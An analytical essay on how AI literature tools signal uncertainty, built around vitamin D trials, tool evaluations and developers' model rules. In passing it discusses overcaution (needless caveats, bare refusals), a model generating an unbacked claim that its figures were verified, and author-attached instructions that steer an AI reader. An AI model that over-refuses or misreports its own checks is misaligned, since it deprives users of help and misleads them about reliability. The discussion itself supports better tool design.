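Tools that find the 2025 paper can still give different impressions of it. *Regulation of Renal and Extrarenal Calcitriol Synthesis and Its Clinical Implications* says that vitamin D reduced the risk "only non-significantly", while the 2025 paper's own abstract says that it did not significantly affect the risk. A citation checker should accept either wording, but a hurried reader may remember "reduced" from one and "did not affect" from the other.

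The third answer has a confidence marker:

> Vitamin D supplements help prevent acute respiratory infections. Confidence: 75%.

It isn't clear what the 75 per cent refers to. If we treat the 2025 interval as a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and ignore any bias in the trials, the chance that vitamin D prevents any infections is about 97 per cent. The chance is about 75 per cent that it prevents at least one per 100 people, and about 4 per cent that it prevents at least three. "Help prevent" could mean any of these. The figure might also be the tool's confidence that it has interpreted the paper correctly, which should be far higher than 75 per cent. Readers can't check the figure because the answer cites no source.

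The fourth answer combines the signals:

> Vitamin D may reduce infections a little, but the best current evidence doesn't show a clear benefit for people in general. A meta-analysis of 40 placebo-controlled trials found slightly lower odds of infection with vitamin D, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.94, 95% interval 0.88 to 1.00; Jolliffe 2025, abstract). I calculate from these figures that if half of people would normally get an infection, vitamin D would prevent about one or two infections per 100 people, and possibly none. A 2017 analysis of 25 trials did find protection (Martineau 2017, abstract). The evidence is of moderate quality because unfavourable small trials may be missing (Jolliffe 2025, results). I am confident that I have reported these figures correctly because software matched them to the papers, but I did not read the individual trials.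 I could not establish whether children or people who take small daily doses benefit more. The 2025 review's search ended on 30 April 2024, and I did not search for later trials.

| Possible problem | Fluent answer | Citations only | Single figure | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misreported a paper | Hidden | Visible if the reader opens the paper | Hidden | Visible after a quick check |
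| A newer analysis disagrees | Hidden | Visible only if the reader searches for it | Hidden | Stated if the tool found it |
| The evidence is weak | Hidden | Visible only to someone who reads the paper critically | Mixed with other doubts | Stated |
| The tool missed relevant trials | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Suggested by the search date |

The statement about children shows why the last part of the answer needs care. In the 2025 analysis, the odds ratio for ages 1 to 15 was 0.74, which is significant on its own. But *The 2024 Endocrine Society Guideline on Vitamin D* notes that a further analysis found no evidence that the effect differed by age. A tool that quoted only the 0.74 would cite the analysis accurately but probably give too favourable an impression.

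The evidence on deficient people is even harder to interpret. In 2017, very deficient people who took daily or weekly doses had an odds ratio of 0.30. In 2025, the figure for very deficient people on any schedule was 0.98, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.20. Because the groups differ, the second result doesn't strictly refute the first, but it makes a large benefit look much less likely. Large trials may not settle the question if they enroll too few deficient people. Wang, Sha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Impact of Vitamin D Supplementation on Hospitalizations for Infection* that the largest trial on hospital admissions for infection mostly enrolled older Australians who already had enough vitamin D.

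The combined answer is several times as long as the first, which is a weakness because readers tend to trust longer answers more, whether or not they are right. Its statement about matching the figures is also worthless if the model merely generated it. The software that did the matching should write that sentence, and omit it if the matching failed.

### What deployed science tools show

Existing tools each provide some of these signals. Elicit, which searches for papers and extracts their data into tables, cites sources sentence by sentence and shows supporting quotations. Readers can easily check individual claims this way, but they can't tell whether a study is missing. Lau and Golder (2025) compared Elicit's searches with those behind four published evidence reviews. Elicit found about 40 per cent of the studies included in the reviews, compared with about 95 per cent for the original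 searches. A much larger share of Elicit's results was relevant, so it is better suited to finding a few good papers than to finding all of them.

For yes-or-no questions, Consensus also summarises the evidence as a whole. Its "Consensus Meter" sorts the papers it finds by whether they answer yes, no or something in between, and shows the share of each. This is easy to grasp, but counting papers is a poor way to combine them. A count gives the smallest vitamin D trial, with 34 participants, the same weight as the largest, with 16,000. It also tends to turn "no significant effect" into "no". For the five meta-analyses published before 2017, it would have shown 40 per cent yes and 60 per cent no, although the three counted as "no" were inconclusive and did not show that vitamin D fails.

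OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, puts numbered references in the text of its answers. Hurt and colleagues (2025) had primary care physicians rate its answers on five patient cases. They gave high marks for clarity and relevance, but the answers mostly supported plans the physicians had already made. Such ratings measure satisfaction, not whether the citations support the text.

Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, has the most informative test of the four. It takes a dataset and a research goal, alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours, and writes a report in which every statement links to a paper or to the code that produced it. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report that outside scientists judged 79.4 per cent of 102 statements accurate. The figure was 85.5 per cent for statements from data analysis and 82.1 per cent for statements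 from the literature, but 57.9 per cent for those that combined or interpreted findings.

There were only 19 interpretive statements, so that last figure could be off by 20 points either way. The pattern still makes sense, because a link can take the reader to the code or the paper, but an interpretation goes beyond both and the reader has to judge that step herself. Kosmos could label each statement by type and show the accuracy measured for that type, which would give readers a crude warning based on testing.

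These tests measured different things, so the figures can't rank the tools. They also date from 2025, and the tools have probably changed since.

### What developers ask of their models

Most science tools run on general models, whose developers publish rules for how the models should express uncertainty. In the October 2025 version of its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under these rules, the model should express uncertainty when doing so would or should change what the user does, and should be more explicit when the stakes are high.

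Its examples show that hedging can also be a fault. If a user asks what a pill in a blurry photograph is for, the response should be that the label is unreadable, followed by a request for the drug's name. Both guessing ibuprofen and replying only "I can't answer that" break the rule. The number of extinct species of large animals can be given as "100-150" but not as "127".

Under that guidance, the model should by default avoid percentages and confidence intervals and use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be". These defaults suit conversation but fit science tools badly, because readers vary widely in how they interpret such phrases, and a numerical range reduces trust less than verbal hedging does. Developers can override the defaults and should do so in science tools.

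The guidance also lists causes of uncertainty, including gaps in the model's knowledge, outdated information and questions that nobody can answer definitively. It has no separate category for studies that are few, weak or conflicting. A model that followed it could say that vitamin D "might" reduce infections without making clear whether the trials were inconclusive or the model's information about them was unreliable.

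In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec and clarified how models should handle false premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October, it reorganised the Spec around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The revision also removed much of the detailed style guidance. These are goals, and OpenAI admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

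Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to acknowledge what it doesn't know and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, even where the evidence conflicts with the position of an official scientific body. When such a conflict arises in a medical question, the answer should also state the official position, since a clinician may have to justify departing from it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as an appeal to character and virtue. The difference may matter little for calibration, because both approaches have to pass the same tests.

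Both companies also want their models to be less cautious in some ways. The constitution counts needless caveats as a failure. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the change reflected user feedback. Removing a caveat that tells the reader nothing is an improvement. But users easily notice when a caveat is annoying and seldom find out when it was right, so acting on their feedback will also tend to remove useful caveats, such as "The review's search ended in April 2024", which a hurried reader would want deleted.

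### Fitting the answer to the reader and the stakes

The Spec's ranking gives an order without saying how far apart the outcomes are, and the distances decide what a tool should do. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.7 and no answer 0. The penalties for wrong answers depend on who is asking and why. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected values are

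stating it plainly = p − (1 − p) × penalty for a confident error

hedging = 0.7 × p − (1 − p) × penalty for a hedged error

and the tool should choose whichever is higher, or decline if both are negative. The penalties below are invented.

| Reader and task | Penalty, hedged error | Penalty, confident error | Decline below | State plainly above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist who will open the source anyway | 0.2 | 0.4 | 22% | 40% |
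| Student writing an essay | 0.5 | 2 | 42% | 83% |
| Clinician choosing a dose | 3 | 20 | 81% | 98% |

When its confidence falls between the two thresholds, the tool should answer with a hedge. At 90 per cent confidence, it should answer the student plainly but hedge for the clinician. At 70 per cent, it should decline to give the clinician a dose. This extends the simple rule for when to answer, and both rules are only as good as the tool's calibration.

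The specialist's thresholds are low because she can check answers with little effort. She has access to the journals, knows which trials should be included and would notice if one were missing. For the vitamin D question, she needs the odds ratio, the choice of statistical model and the search date, but not an explanation of odds ratios. A marker for model uncertainty helps her less because she can often judge that uncertainty herself.

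A clinician might recognise a wrong dose but has little time to look for one, and any harm from an error falls on the patient. She needs the supporting passage beside the claim, the quality of the evidence and some indication of whether the trials included patients like hers. If her patient is severely deficient, the tool should lead with the result for deficient people rather than the average for everyone, and add that the interval for that result is wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm.

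A student has more time but may not know what to check. She is the reader most likely to take a list of real citations as proof, so she benefits most from a sentence explaining why the conclusion changed between 2017 and 2025. A percentage helps her only if the answer states exactly what it is the probability of.

### One format or several

These differences are a reason to adapt the format. Signals take attention to read, and a reader who has to skip three lines in every answer will soon skip the important one too. In *Agentic publications*, Pugliese, Kourousias and colleagues (2025) propose complementing the traditional scientific paper with an interactive system that readers can "zoom". A policymaker might see the consensus, an expert the underlying data, and a student simpler language. Citations would open the source behind each statement.

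The same proposal shows how adaptation can go wrong. Authors could attach instructions that shape the system's reasoning, such as telling it to ignore string theory. Pugliese and colleagues would have authors sign these instructions so that readers could separate the evidence from the author's views. Signing is a sensible safeguard, but it gives readers one more thing to check, and many would not check it.

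A uniform format makes omissions visible. If every answer has a line for evidence quality and another for what the tool could not establish, a reader will notice when one is blank. When the layout changes from answer to answer, a missing warning looks like a design choice. Uniform answers are also easier to audit, since an outside tester can collect a thousand of them and compare the stated confidence with the results. Tailoring answers to each reader also causes problems when they are shared, since a clinician may paste one into a message to a patient, who then reads a version meant for somebody else.

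A tool that adapts must also guess who is asking. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Spec tells models to use context and user history but not to overgeneralise from them. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a worried parent uses a technical term and the tool takes her for a pharmacologist, it could leave out the explanation she most needs.

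The two arguments mostly concern different parts of an answer, so a tool can satisfy both. The findings, sources, evidence rating, search date and list of gaps should be the same for every reader. The order, the vocabulary and how much is shown before the reader clicks for more can vary, preferably according to a setting the reader chose rather than a guess by the tool. The threshold for declining to answer should depend on the question, since a wrong dose is dangerous no matter who asks for it.
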